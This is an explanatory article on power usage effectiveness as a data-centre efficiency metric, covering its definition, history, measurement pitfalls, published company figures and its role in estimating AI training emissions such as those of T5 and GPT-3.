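# Power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a measure of data-centre efficiency, and what it misses for AI

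## What does power usage effectiveness measure?

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of all the energy a data centre uses to the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A data centre is a building, or part of one, full of computers that store, process and transmit data. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0, which would mean that all the site's energy went to those computers. Real sites have higher PUEs because they also need electricity for uses such as cooling, backup power and lighting. PUE is the data-centre industry's standard efficiency measure, and most estimates of the carbon footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) models use it as a multiplier.

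In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used around 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is around 945 terawatt-hours. Servers with specialised chips, mostly for AI, account for almost half of the projected increase. Cooling and other building services, the overhead that PUE is meant to capture, account for around a fifth.

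### Following the electricity in and the heat out

*Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) describes how electricity usually travels through the building. It comes from the utility at around 12,000 volts or more, passes the meter and enters the switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers that direct it around the site and cut it off if something goes wrong. Transformers then lower the voltage, because the equipment it supplies runs on about 120 to 240 volts. Generators provide backup power during long outages.

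The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes next. It is usually a bank of batteries that keeps the computers running when the grid fails. In the most common design, the UPS converts all the power from alternating to direct current and back again, even when the grid is working, and each conversion loses some of it as heat. Van Geet and Sickinger put the efficiency of these units at 85% to 90% in the 1990s and at 95% or higher in 2023. In their example, the computers in a 15,000-square-foot data centre use 13,140 megawatt-hours a year, and raising the UPS's efficiency from 90% to 95% saves about 768 megawatt-hours. The total saving is larger because the cooling plant also has less heat to remove.

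Power goes from the UPS to power distribution units (PDUs), which split it among many machines and often contain another transformer, and then to the racks. A rack is a metal cabinet that holds servers, the computers that do the processing. According to the IEA, servers use on average around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage systems around 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Ordinary servers run on central processing units (CPUs). AI servers also have accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators have greatly increased the power used in the same space. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reported that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large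 refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server becomes heat, which must be moved outdoors. In a traditional large facility, fans inside the servers blow room air over the chips. Air handlers draw in the hot air and pass its heat to a loop of chilled water. Pumps send the water to chillers (in effect, very large refrigerators), which move the heat into another water loop. Cooling towers then release the heat outside by evaporating some of that water. Smaller sites often use packaged air conditioners instead. In cool weather, operators can avoid running the compressors by letting in outside air or using the cooling towers without the chillers, which engineers call "free cooling".

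Many high-density sites now use liquid cooling, in which a circulating liquid removes heat from the chips and replaces most of the airflow from server fans. The liquid may flow through metal plates on the chips, or the whole server may sit in a bath of fluid that does not conduct electricity. Either way, pumps take over much of the fans' work.

The share of electricity that goes to this overhead varies widely. The IEA puts cooling at about 7% of total consumption in efficient "hyperscale" data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies run, and at over 30% in less efficient ones that ordinary businesses run for themselves. Van Geet and Sickinger compare two large neighbouring facilities owned by the same company, with similar computing loads. One used many separate air-cooled units, and just over a third of its electricity reached the computing equipment. The other had a central air-handling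 system, and almost two-thirds did. Their PUEs were a little under 3 and a little over 1.5 respectively, the kind of difference the metric's inventors wanted it to show.

### The formula and what goes into it

The definition now in force is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission:

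PUE = total facility energy ÷ IT equipment energy

Here "IT" stands for information technology. Both quantities are in kilowatt-hours and cover the same 12 months, so despite its name the metric compares energy and not power. *xPUE* (2025), a proposal for extending the metric to cloud computing, also gives the formula in a form that makes its meaning easier to see:

PUE = 1 + (overhead ÷ IT equipment energy)

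Overhead is the energy a facility uses that does not go to IT equipment, so measuring it depends on which equipment counts as IT. The Green Grid, the industry association that launched PUE, sorted equipment into an IT class and a facility class, and ISO/IEC keep broadly the same division. The IT class includes servers, storage, and network and telecommunications equipment, as well as extras that staff use to manage them, such as monitors and workstations. The facility class includes the cooling system, lighting, lifts, security and fire detection. It also includes switchgear, transformers, generators, UPS and distribution equipment, though only the energy these lose counts as overhead.

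Whether a machine counts as IT can depend more on its job than its type. A server that only runs the building's cooling controls belongs to the facility, while a laptop that an engineer uses to manage other servers counts as IT. A site also can't lower its energy total by buying chilled water from a district network, because it must add the electricity the supplier used to make and deliver the cooling. If that figure is unknown, the site adds a default of 0.4 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of heat removed.

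The two lists part ways inside the rack. ISO/IEC include fans, pumps and power distribution there in IT energy, whereas The Green Grid's table put rack-level distribution and in-rack cooling with the facility. This sounds like a technicality, but take a site with 10 megawatts (MW) of IT load and 11 MW in total, and suppose that 0.2 MW of its overhead is pumps inside the racks. Move those pumps to the IT side and the PUE drops from 1.10 to about 1.08, with no change in the electricity bill. (Fans and power supplies inside the servers themselves are on the IT side in both lists.)

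The same site shows how easily people misread the number. Its PUE is 11 ÷ 10 = 1.10, and its overhead is 1 MW. That is 10% of the IT load but only 9.1% of the total. The digits after the decimal point always describe overhead relative to IT energy, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), a study of the electricity that AI training uses, makes explicit. So "a PUE of 1.10 means that 10% of the electricity goes to overhead" is wrong, though not by much. At higher values the mistake becomes serious:

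| PUE | Overhead as a share of IT energy | Overhead as a share of total energy | DCiE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 10% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 1.50 | 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 2.00 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.00 | 200% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The last column shows data centre infrastructure efficiency (DCiE), which is the inverse of PUE, or IT equipment energy divided by total facility energy. DCiE is arguably more intuitive because it runs from 0 to 100%, but PUE became more widely used.

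Neither figure measures carbon emissions. To calculate emissions, an analyst multiplies the total energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, in kilograms of CO2 equivalent (a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale). If the 11 MW site ran steadily for a year on a grid with a carbon intensity of 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, it would use 96,360 megawatt-hours and cause about 38,500 metric tons of CO2 equivalent (tCO2e). Around 3,500 of those tons would come from the overhead. On a grid with half the carbon intensity, total and overhead emissions would both halve, but the PUE would still be 1.10.

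### Where the metric came from, and what it was for

The engineer Christian Belady first presented PUE at an Uptime Institute symposium in April 2006. In *The Polarization of the Data Center Industry (at least for now)*, Belady writes that the industry had paid little attention to efficiency until that year. He and a colleague, Chris Malone, published a paper on the metric later in 2006. At the April symposium, Belady and others from the computer maker HP also met people from the chipmaker AMD to discuss starting a consortium. The resulting group, The Green Grid, was announced ten months after the symposium and made PUE the subject of one of its first white papers.

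That white paper, from February 2007, also proposed the reciprocal of PUE under the name "data center efficiency", or DCE. In a follow-up paper, The Green Grid blamed DCE's limited success on a misconception about what data centre efficiency means, and added the word "infrastructure" to the name to make DCiE. The confusion was understandable, because "data center efficiency" sounds like a measure of the whole data centre, computers included, which the association had not intended. T&D World's *green grid completes three key technology deliverables*, a trade-press report on the revised paper, also describes PUE and its reciprocal as measures of infrastructure efficiency. The Green Grid was working separately on productivity metrics, which would cover the computing.

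About four years after PUE's launch, an interviewer asked Belady about a metric for the useful work a data centre does. Belady supported the idea but expected it to be "an order of magnitude more difficult to get broad acceptance" for such a metric than for PUE, according to the blog post *Microsoft's Christian Belady says time to move on, PUE was the past*. PUE had the advantage that an operator could calculate it from meter readings without first deciding what counts as useful work.

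In January 2010, industry groups and US government agencies met to agree on common measurements and chose PUE as the preferred energy efficiency metric for data centres, according to ENERGY STAR's *Data Center Metrics Task Force Recommendations V2*. The Green Grid later handed the metric over to ISO and IEC, which published it as ISO/IEC 30134-2 in 2016 and replaced that standard with a second edition in January 2026.

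The Green Grid originally offered PUE as a way for operators to estimate their own efficiency, look for improvements and "compare the results against other data centers". ISO/IEC now say that PUE "shall not be used to compare different data centres", because weather, backup requirements and the way a site uses its IT equipment all affect the result. An operator can still use PUE to find waste in a facility's power and cooling, track changes over the years and set a target for a new design. ISO/IEC set no limits or targets of their own.

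### In what sense does PUE "omit" computing?

PUE is the total energy used by a data centre's IT equipment and infrastructure, divided by the energy used by the IT equipment. Critics often complain that PUE leaves out the energy of the computing equipment or the infrastructure, but taken literally this is false, because the total includes both. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026), a critique of how European Union rules measure data centres, explains this before criticising the metric on other grounds.

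The more careful criticism of PUE is that it does not measure how efficiently the IT equipment uses energy. *Measuring IT Carbon Footprint* (2023) says that PUE "does not include the energy efficiency of the IT equipment", and *xPUE* criticises the metric for ignoring how effectively a site uses its computing resources. The ISO/IEC standard's own list of things that PUE does not take into account begins with the energy efficiency of the IT load, its utilisation (roughly, how much of the computing capacity is doing work) and its productivity. The formula includes the energy that enters the servers but not what they do with it, so in effect it counts all of that energy as well used.

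A data centre can cut its energy use and end up with a worse PUE. *AxPUE* (2013), an early proposal for metrics that would cover applications, describes a data centre that improves its software so that the servers need much less energy, while the rest of the building uses about as much as before. If better software cut the 10 MW site's IT load to 8 MW and the overhead stayed at 1 MW, total demand would fall from 11 MW to 9 MW, but PUE would rise from 1.10 to about 1.13. If the overhead shrank in proportion to the IT load instead, the site would save 2.2 MW and its PUE would stay at 1.10.

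There is a reasonable case for leaving out of PUE how efficiently the servers are used. The people who design a building's cooling usually have no say over which servers go into it or what software they run, so it would be strange to judge them on whether those servers sit idle. The engineer James Hamilton argues roughly this in *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)*, where he says that PUE lets people discuss power distribution and cooling equipment without having to agree on the type of server or how busy it is. He also thinks the metric has clear problems and is easy to game, but still finds it useful. That seems fair for engineers discussing chillers and transformers.

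PUE works much less well as a measure of the whole operation's efficiency. Horner and Azevedo argued in 2016 that the metric was "overloaded and overvalued" in that role, and *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) repeats their criticism in its literature review and considers it even more pressing for AI. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a paper on misleading efficiency claims, adds that large data centres already operate at a PUE of roughly 1.1 to 1.2 while their total electricity use keeps climbing, because the IT load is growing faster than the overhead can shrink. If a company improved its PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 while its IT load grew from 10 MW to 20 MW, its overhead would fall from 5 MW to 2 MW, but its total draw from the grid would rise from 15 MW to 22 MW.

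## How is PUE measured, and can published figures be compared?

Operators usually read total facility energy from the utility meter. IT equipment energy is harder to establish because they can meter it at any of several points between the UPS and the servers.

### Where the meter sits

The Green Grid described three levels of measurement. At the basic level, the operator measures the IT load once a month at the output of the UPS. At the intermediate level, the operator measures it daily at the output of the PDUs, and at the advanced level, every 15 minutes at the input of the IT equipment.

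*Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011), which industry groups and US government agencies wrote after agreeing to use PUE, describes the same three meter positions and explains which losses are counted as IT energy at each. A reading at the UPS output includes all losses in the PDUs and cables. A reading at the PDU output excludes the losses in the PDU's transformer. Only a reading at the socket excludes all distribution losses and the energy used by rack-mounted fans, which ISO/IEC now treat as IT equipment.

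Take the 10 MW site again, with its total of 11 MW, and suppose that the PDUs lose 0.2 MW and the cables after them lose 0.1 MW:

| Meter position | Reading for "IT" | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| UPS output | 10.3 MW | 1.07 |
| PDU output | 10.1 MW | 1.09 |
| IT equipment input | 10.0 MW | 1.10 |

The building and its electricity bill are the same in every row. The PUE differs by only 0.03, but the apparent overhead drops from 10% of IT energy to 6.8%, a reduction of about a third. In a wasteful building that drew 15 MW in total, moving the meter would change the PUE from 1.50 to 1.46, a difference few people would care about. The position of the meter matters more as a site's PUE gets closer to 1.0.

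Mistakes can add to the effect. Some sites run cooling units from the same UPS as the servers, and the task force's guide requires operators to meter that cooling load separately and subtract it. If 0.2 MW of cooling ran from this site's UPS and nobody subtracted it, the "IT" reading would be 10.5 MW and the PUE 1.05.

Operators can also choose how to measure the total. Yuventi and Mehdizadeh (2013), in *A Critical Analysis of Power Usage Effectiveness*, point out that a meter on the building's side of the utility transformer misses the transformer's losses. Some operators also leave out lighting or security, arguing that the servers don't need them. In a typical breakdown that the paper cites, lighting is 1% of the total, and leaving it out lowers the PUE from 1.79 to 1.77.

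If a meter adds up kilowatt-hours, its total for the year is the same whether staff read it 12 times or 35,000 times. Frequent readings mainly help them find faults, such as a cooling unit that runs all night unnecessarily. Frequency does affect the calculated PUE if the instrument shows only the power at that moment. Twelve readings taken on weekday mornings, for example, would miss the hot afternoons when the chillers work hardest.

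### A year's energy or the best day of the year

Yuventi and Mehdizadeh's critique centres on that difference between power and energy. They treat PUE as a ratio of power at one instant, and argue that operators are likely to publish the lowest value they have seen or calculated. They compare two hypothetical, identical data centres, one in mild San Francisco and one in Chicago, where winters are colder and summers hotter. Both use outside air for cooling when they can. Chicago's cold winter gives it the lower minimum PUE, 1.68 against 1.78, but its average over the year is higher, at 1.86 against 1.82. If each had a steady IT load of 10 MW, the Chicago site would use about 3,500 megawatt-hours a year more than the San Francisco site.

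The paper shows how reporting a minimum value could mislead, but its two sites are hypothetical and it has no data on how often operators do this. It proposes dividing a year's total energy by a year's server energy and calling the result "energy usage effectiveness" (EUE), or else averaging PUE over at least a year. The new name didn't catch on, but ISO/IEC's 12-month definition of PUE is much the same measure.

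The 2011 task force had already "strongly" recommended calculating PUE from annual energy use. But it let operators without energy meters compare the peak power demand of the IT load with that of the whole site, provided electricity was the site's only source of energy. It warned that such a snapshot can miss the effect of changing loads. A PUE from that period could therefore follow official guidance but reflect power demand at only one moment.

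Design values also cause confusion. An engineer calculates a design PUE before the building opens, often from manufacturers' efficiency figures for equipment at full load. But builders size power and cooling equipment for the worst case, so in normal operation it runs at part load, where it is usually less efficient. Yuventi and Mehdizadeh warn that ignoring this makes the data centre look more efficient than it turns out to be.

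Companies still publish both kinds of figure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reports an average PUE of 1.23 for its London data centres in 2025 in its *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). AWS's *Georgia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), for the US state, gives a "design" PUE. Both entries appear under the heading "Efficiencies of Scale", so a reader could easily compare them without noticing that only the London figure describes a year of operation.

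### Climate, shared buildings and partial PUE

Two careful annual figures may differ for reasons that have little to do with how well the sites are managed, most obviously weather, which determines how often a site can use free cooling. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, compared 519 data centres, about 5% of those listed worldwide. In the sample, 78% of data centres in China had a PUE below 1.5, compared with only 27% in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa.

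Heat is only part of the explanation. Dietrich and Donnellan also blame less sophisticated cooling systems and a shortage of skilled staff, and they found some sites in hot regions with PUEs below 1.3. PUE also varies with facility size. Among facilities with a power demand under 1 MW, 37% had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 67% of those over 20 MW. A country with many small server rooms will therefore compare badly with others, whatever its climate.

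Different accounting rules can also give the same site different PUEs. Suppose a data centre with 10 MW of IT load and 0.5 MW of other overhead buys all its cooling from a district chilled-water network, which removes 10 MW of heat. The 2011 task force counted each unit of chilled water as 0.31 units of electricity, which would add 3.1 MW and give a PUE of 1.36. ISO/IEC's default of 0.4 would add 4 MW and give a PUE of 1.45. Rooftop solar panels don't affect PUE under the task force's rules, which count their output the same way as grid electricity.

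A data centre may also occupy one floor of an office building. The task force let operators leave out the electricity used by lobbies, toilets and lifts that they share with other tenants, but not by rooms that serve only the data centre. It confined its advice to data centres with their own power and cooling systems. Where one chiller serves both the computers and the offices, the PUE depends on how much of the chiller's electricity is attributed to the data centre.

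Partial PUE (pPUE) covers one part of a site. The operator draws a boundary around a zone, such as a hall or a prefabricated module, and divides all the energy used inside it by the IT energy used inside it. If a hall in the 10 MW site has 4 MW of servers and 0.12 MW of fans and pumps, its pPUE is 1.03. The chillers, UPS and transformers that serve the hall are outside the boundary, so their energy doesn't count. The figure may be very useful to an engineer who wants to improve the hall's airflow, but it would be misleading in a brochure beside another company's whole-site PUE of 1.10. Yuventi and Mehdizadeh note that an operator can't simply add up the pPUEs of the zones to get the PUE of the site.

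### Why the industry average has barely moved

The longest-running set of PUE figures comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and studies data centres. It has collected them from operators since 2007, when the average was 2.50. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 from 644 responses. Most of the improvement came early. The average was 1.98 in 2011 and 1.65 in 2014, and since 2020 it has stayed between 1.52 and 1.59.

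Donnellan and colleagues attribute the early fall in PUE to cheap fixes. Operators found they could supply warmer air to the servers without harming them. They put up barriers between hot and cold aisles and covered empty slots in racks, so hot exhaust air no longer mixed with the cold supply. They also bought better motors and controls. Once most sites had done this, the remaining improvements to old buildings were expensive or meant interrupting the computers' work.

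Since then, progress has come mainly from new buildings, which routinely reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower where the climate suits efficient cooling. But operators keep the old ones running because demand is strong and new equipment is costly and slow to arrive. In the survey, 27% of respondents work in a data centre more than 15 years old, and 23% work in a data centre with a PUE below 1.3. Donnellan and colleagues expect PUE to keep improving slowly, partly because much of the new construction is in subtropical and desert regions.

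The 1.52 average gives a small server room the same weight as an enormous campus. When respondents gave the PUE of their organisation's largest data centre, the average was 1.45. However, Dietrich and Donnellan say the 2025 survey's main PUE question was about the largest site, so Uptime's publications differ on what the headline figure describes. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights each facility by its capacity, which lowers the 2026 average to 1.36. The weighted average has improved faster than the unweighted one since at least 2024.

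A small example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose nine sites each have 1 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.6, and a tenth has 30 MW and a PUE of 1.2. The plain average is 1.56, but the ten sites together draw 50.4 MW to run 39 MW of computers, a ratio of 1.29. The plain average describes the typical data centre, while the weighted average is much closer to the overhead on a typical kilowatt-hour of computing. It is still approximate because Uptime weights by capacity, and a half-empty building uses less energy than its capacity suggests.

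Both averages come from operators who chose to answer and supplied their own figures, not from a random sample of the world's data centres. The series is good evidence of a long-term trend but weaker evidence of a change of 0.02 from one year to the next.

### What the large companies publish

The big cloud companies report much lower PUEs. Google and AWS publish their 2025 averages on their websites, and Microsoft gives one for its 2025 financial year in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Equinix's *Environmental initiatives* is a useful contrast because Equinix runs colocation sites, where customers rent space for their own equipment.

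| Source | PUE | Period | Overhead on 10 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fleet average | 1.09 | January to December 2025 | 0.9 MW |
| AWS, global average | 1.14 | 2025 | 1.4 MW |
| Microsoft, global average | 1.17 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 1.7 MW |
| Uptime Institute, weighted by capacity | 1.36 | 2026 survey | 3.6 MW |
| Equinix, annual average | 1.37 | 2025 | 3.7 MW |
| Uptime Institute, per facility | 1.52 | 2026 survey | 5.2 MW |

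The evidence for Meta is weaker. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a trade-press ranking, puts the PUE of Meta's "next-generation" campuses in the low 1.1 range. This third-party figure covers only the company's newest sites, so it shouldn't be read as a company-wide average.

The large gaps in the table are real. Moving the meter could lower a building's PUE from 1.52 to 1.09 only if the cables and PDUs lost almost 40% as much energy as the servers use. The small gaps are less reliable. AWS and Microsoft differ by 0.03, which is as much as the choice of meter changed the result in the 10 MW example, and their reporting years overlap by only six months. These figures are too weak a basis for saying which company runs its buildings better.

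Outside checking of PUE is also limited. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) includes a review by the accountants Deloitte & Touche of the company's main figures on emissions, energy, water and waste, but the tables listed in the review do not include PUE.

How efficient a company looks also depends on which average it is compared with. Google says its data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. This matches Uptime's per-facility average, since Google's overhead of 0.09 is about 83% less than the average of 0.52. Against the capacity-weighted PUE of 1.36, the saving would be 75%. Amazon compares its PUE of 1.14 with averages of 1.25 for public cloud providers and 1.63 for businesses' on-premises data centres. Its overhead is 44% lower than the cloud average and 78% lower than the on-premises one. All these percentages can be correct, but a company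 choosing between cloud providers would learn little from the comparison with on-premises sites.

### From a fleet average to one AI cluster

An AI model usually runs on a cluster, a large group of accelerators wired together in one or a few buildings. The owner's fleet-average PUE can be a poor guide to that cluster's overhead. AWS's worldwide average is 1.14 and its London average is 1.23, while Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a PUE close to 1.04 for AWS's best sites. A cluster with 50 MW of IT load would have 7 MW of overhead at the worldwide average, 2 MW at 1.04 and 11.5 MW at 1.23.

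New clusters also have little effect on a company's fleet-average PUE. Suppose a company runs 2,000 MW of IT equipment at a PUE of 1.14 and opens a 50 MW AI cluster with a PUE of 1.30. Its fleet average is still 1.14 to two decimal places. The same would be true if the new cluster had an unusually low PUE, as it might with liquid cooling. A cluster that is only partly full may have a high PUE for a while, because some of the overhead is fixed.

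The period a figure covers also matters. Microsoft's published average runs only to June 2025, so it excludes clusters the company switched on later. A training run may last only a few weeks or months. If it runs during a hot summer, the overhead may be well above the site's annual average, even when that average is accurate.

Microsoft's figures may exclude some AI computing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Microsoft is leasing a growing amount of data-centre capacity from other firms. Microsoft's table of electricity use by location covers only sites it owns, and excludes the energy it uses to test new buildings before they enter service. If the PUE average of 1.17 follows the same boundary, it excludes the energy used to train models in leased data centres.

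### What to ask about a published PUE

Readers comparing PUE figures first need to know whether each covers one hall, one site, one region or a whole fleet, and whether a fleet figure includes leased buildings. They also need to know whether the figure is a design value or was measured over 12 months, and which 12 months. For a site with a PUE below about 1.2, it also matters where the IT meter sits and which cooling equipment draws power on the server side of it. Anyone claiming to do better than "the industry" needs to name the average used and explain how its compiler weighted it.

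The most useful PUE for a particular AI model is that of the building where it ran, measured over the months it ran there. The two energy totals used to calculate it, in kilowatt-hours, are even more useful, because anyone can then check the division and combine several sites correctly.

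## How is PUE used to estimate a model's carbon footprint?

People outside a data centre rarely know how much energy it used while a particular model was training. They usually estimate the energy from the number of chips and the length of the run, then use PUE to add the building's overhead. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley set out the version of this calculation that many later papers follow. They applied it to five large language models from 2019 and 2020, including Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3.

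### The formula, factor by factor

The calculation has two steps:

Energy (kWh) = hours of training × number of processors × average power per processor (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tCO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg per kWh) ÷ 1,000

Multiplying the number of processors by the hours they ran gives processor-hours, which developers report as GPU-hours when the processors are GPUs. A hundred GPUs running for ten hours come to 1,000 GPU-hours, as do ten GPUs running for a hundred hours. Multiplying this total by the average power per processor gives the energy that the computing equipment used, and multiplying that energy by PUE adds the data centre's overhead.

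The term "average power per processor" is slightly misleading, because the figures that Patterson and colleagues use cover each accelerator's share of the whole server, including memory, the network interface, fans and the host CPU that manages the accelerators. Multiplying these figures by PUE is correct because IT equipment energy also covers the whole server. Multiplying the bare chip's power by PUE would leave out the rest of the server.

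No single party necessarily knows all the factors:

| Factor | Who knows it | What an outsider can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and number of processors | The developer | Total computation divided by the chips' speed |
| Average power per processor | Whoever measures the servers during training | An average from similar models, or the chip's rated maximum |
| PUE | The data-centre operator | A published site or company figure, or a national average |
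| Carbon intensity | The electricity supplier, and operators that track it | A regional or national average |

A chip's rated maximum power, called its thermal design power (TDP), is an imperfect substitute for measured power because it can be too high or too low. The TPU v3 chips that trained T5 have a TDP of 450 watts (W), but Google measured an average of 310 W even with the rest of the server included. For GPT-3's V100 GPUs, the TDP is 300 W and the measured figure is 330 W.

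The formula covers one training run. Patterson and colleagues also give a longer version that adds the energy used to answer every query, but they apply only the training part because training is easier to isolate. They cite Nvidia's estimate that answering queries made up 80% to 90% of the machine-learning workload.

### T5 and GPT-3, worked through

T5 has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The table applies the formula to both models, using the inputs as published by Patterson and colleagues.

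| Step | T5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 512 TPU v3 | 10,000 V100 |
| Training time | 20 days (480 hours) | 14.8 days (355.2 hours) |
| Processor-hours | 245,760 | 3,552,000 |
| × average power | 310 W | 330 W |
| = IT equipment energy | 76.2 MWh | 1,172 MWh |
| × PUE | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| = total energy | 85.3 MWh | 1,289 MWh |
| × carbon intensity | 0.545 kg/kWh | 0.429 kg/kWh |
| = emissions | 46.5 tCO2e | 553 tCO2e |
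| Published result | 85.7 MWh, 46.7 tCO2e | 1,287 MWh, 552 tCO2e |

The small differences from the published results come from rounding. For example, GPT-3's training time is closer to 14.77 days than to 14.8, and using 14.77 in the formula gives exactly 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh, each 1,000 kilowatt-hours) and 552 tCO2e.

The two estimates use different kinds of evidence. The T5 estimate is about as good as such estimates get, because Google measured all the inputs. T5 ran in Google's Taiwan data centre in September 2019, and both the PUE and the carbon intensity are for that site at that time.

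For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues had to gather the inputs from several sources. OpenAI had published the total computation, 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and gave the team the average power, the PUE and the speed of each V100, 24.6 trillion operations per second. The figure of 10,000 GPUs came from an Nvidia press release. Dividing the total computation by the combined speed of 10,000 GPUs gives the training time of 14.8 days. An error in the number of GPUs wouldn't affect the footprint, because 1,000 GPUs would have needed ten times as long and used the same energy.

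Carbon intensity is the weakest input to GPT-3's estimate. OpenAI trained the model in a Microsoft data centre, but the estimate uses the 2020 US average instead of a figure for that site. Google's North Carolina site had a carbon intensity of 0.201 tCO2e per MWh in April 2020, less than half that average. At that intensity, the same 1,287 MWh would have produced about 259 tCO2e.

The 330 W may also not cover the whole server. The team's main table lists it as whole-server power, like the Google figures, but in the appendix the team says only that OpenAI "measured V100s as running GPT-3 at 330W". If OpenAI measured only the GPUs, the true energy use was higher.

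PUE adds about 9 MWh and 5 tCO2e to the estimate for T5, and about 117 MWh and 50 tCO2e to the estimate for GPT-3. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence*, reproduce a table that lists GPT-3's emissions as 502 tons before PUE and 552 after. The 1,287 MWh listed for its energy already includes PUE, so a reader who multiplied it by the carbon intensity and then by the PUE of 1.10 would count the overhead twice and get 607 tons. But the 1,066 MWh listed for Gopher, another large language model, excludes PUE, since it matches the emissions before PUE. Anyone who reuses a published energy figure needs to find out whether it is for the servers alone or for the whole facility.

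Training GPT-3 used 15 times as much energy as training T5, and PUE accounted for almost none of the difference. GPT-3 required nearly eight times as many operations, and its GPUs performed about half as many operations per unit of energy as T5's TPUs. GPT-3's estimated emissions were only 12 times as high because T5 was trained in Taiwan, where electricity had a higher carbon intensity than the US average used for GPT-3.

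These estimates are old, and chips have changed a great deal since. The H100, a later Nvidia GPU, has a TDP of 700 W, more than twice the V100's. The totals illustrate how the method works, but they are a poor guide to the footprint of a model trained in 2026.

### Gross and net emissions

Patterson and colleagues report two emissions figures for each model. For gross emissions, they use the carbon intensity of the local grid. For net emissions, they first subtract the clean electricity the company has bought, but only if a generator on the same grid produced it in the same hour. If Google buys more wind power than it needs at night, the surplus doesn't reduce its net emissions the next afternoon.

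Gross and net figures can be far apart. At Google's Iowa data centre in December 2020, the gross carbon intensity was 0.478 kg per kilowatt-hour and the net was 0.080, a sixth as much, because the company had bought a lot of wind power there. Gross and net were the same for T5 and GPT-3, though for GPT-3 this was only because the team used the US average for both. Switch Transformer, another Google model, had emissions of 72 tCO2e gross and 59 net.

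The usual accounting rules are looser than this. They typically let companies match clean-energy purchases to consumption over a calendar year, so clean power generated in Montana in November can cancel out electricity a data centre in Georgia used in July. Google had matched all its annual electricity use this way since 2017, and on that basis T5's emissions would be zero instead of 47 tons.

Companies now often publish both "location-based" emissions, which correspond to the gross figure, and "market-based" emissions, which take purchases into account. For Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025, the location-based figure is 1,999 tons. The market-based figure is 0 because, according to Meta's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, the company matches 100% of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. A model can therefore have market-based emissions of zero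 even if it used a lot of electricity, whatever the data centre's PUE. Location-based figures are more useful for comparing the electricity used for two models, though they also depend on the local grid's carbon intensity.

### Processors and clean power mattered more than PUE

The same paper has a smaller example that shows how much each factor can change the result. It starts with Transformer (Big), an early language model, training on eight P100 GPUs in an average US data centre. It ends with a more efficient design, Evolved Transformer (Medium), training to the same accuracy on eight of Google's TPU v2 chips in Iowa. Patterson and colleagues based the estimates on power measurements. Net emissions fell from 136 kg to 2.4 kg, a factor of 57, which breaks down as follows:

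| Change | Net emissions fall by a factor of |
|---|---|
| P100 GPU to TPU v2 | 6.2 |
| US average electricity to Iowa's net figure (0.429 to 0.080 kg/kWh) | 5.4 |
| Average US data centre to Iowa (PUE 1.59 to 1.11) | 1.4 |
| Transformer to Evolved Transformer | 1.2 |

The more efficient data centre cut the energy for the original model from 316 to 221 kWh, a worthwhile saving. Changing the processor saved more, cutting the energy for the Evolved Transformer from 185 to 30 kWh.

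The energy mix ranks so high only because of Google's wind purchases. In gross terms, which exclude those purchases, Iowa's electricity was slightly more carbon-intensive than the US average, at 0.478 against 0.429. The move to Iowa therefore cut the original model's gross emissions by only 22%, although it cut the energy by 30%. All four changes together cut gross emissions by a factor of about 9.5, with PUE contributing the second most, after the processor.

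The ranking also depends on the starting point. The comparison is between Google's own chip at one of its best-supplied sites and a GPU in an average building, and most of the authors worked at Google. A developer who already used efficient chips would gain less from switching. But PUE can't fall below 1.0, and the other factors have no such limit. If a model trains in a building with a PUE of 1.11, lowering the PUE to 1.0 would save only another 10% of the energy. The five large models all ran at PUEs between 1.09 and 1.12, while their energy use ranged from 24 to 1,287 MWh.

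### Do developers of recent models publish the inputs?

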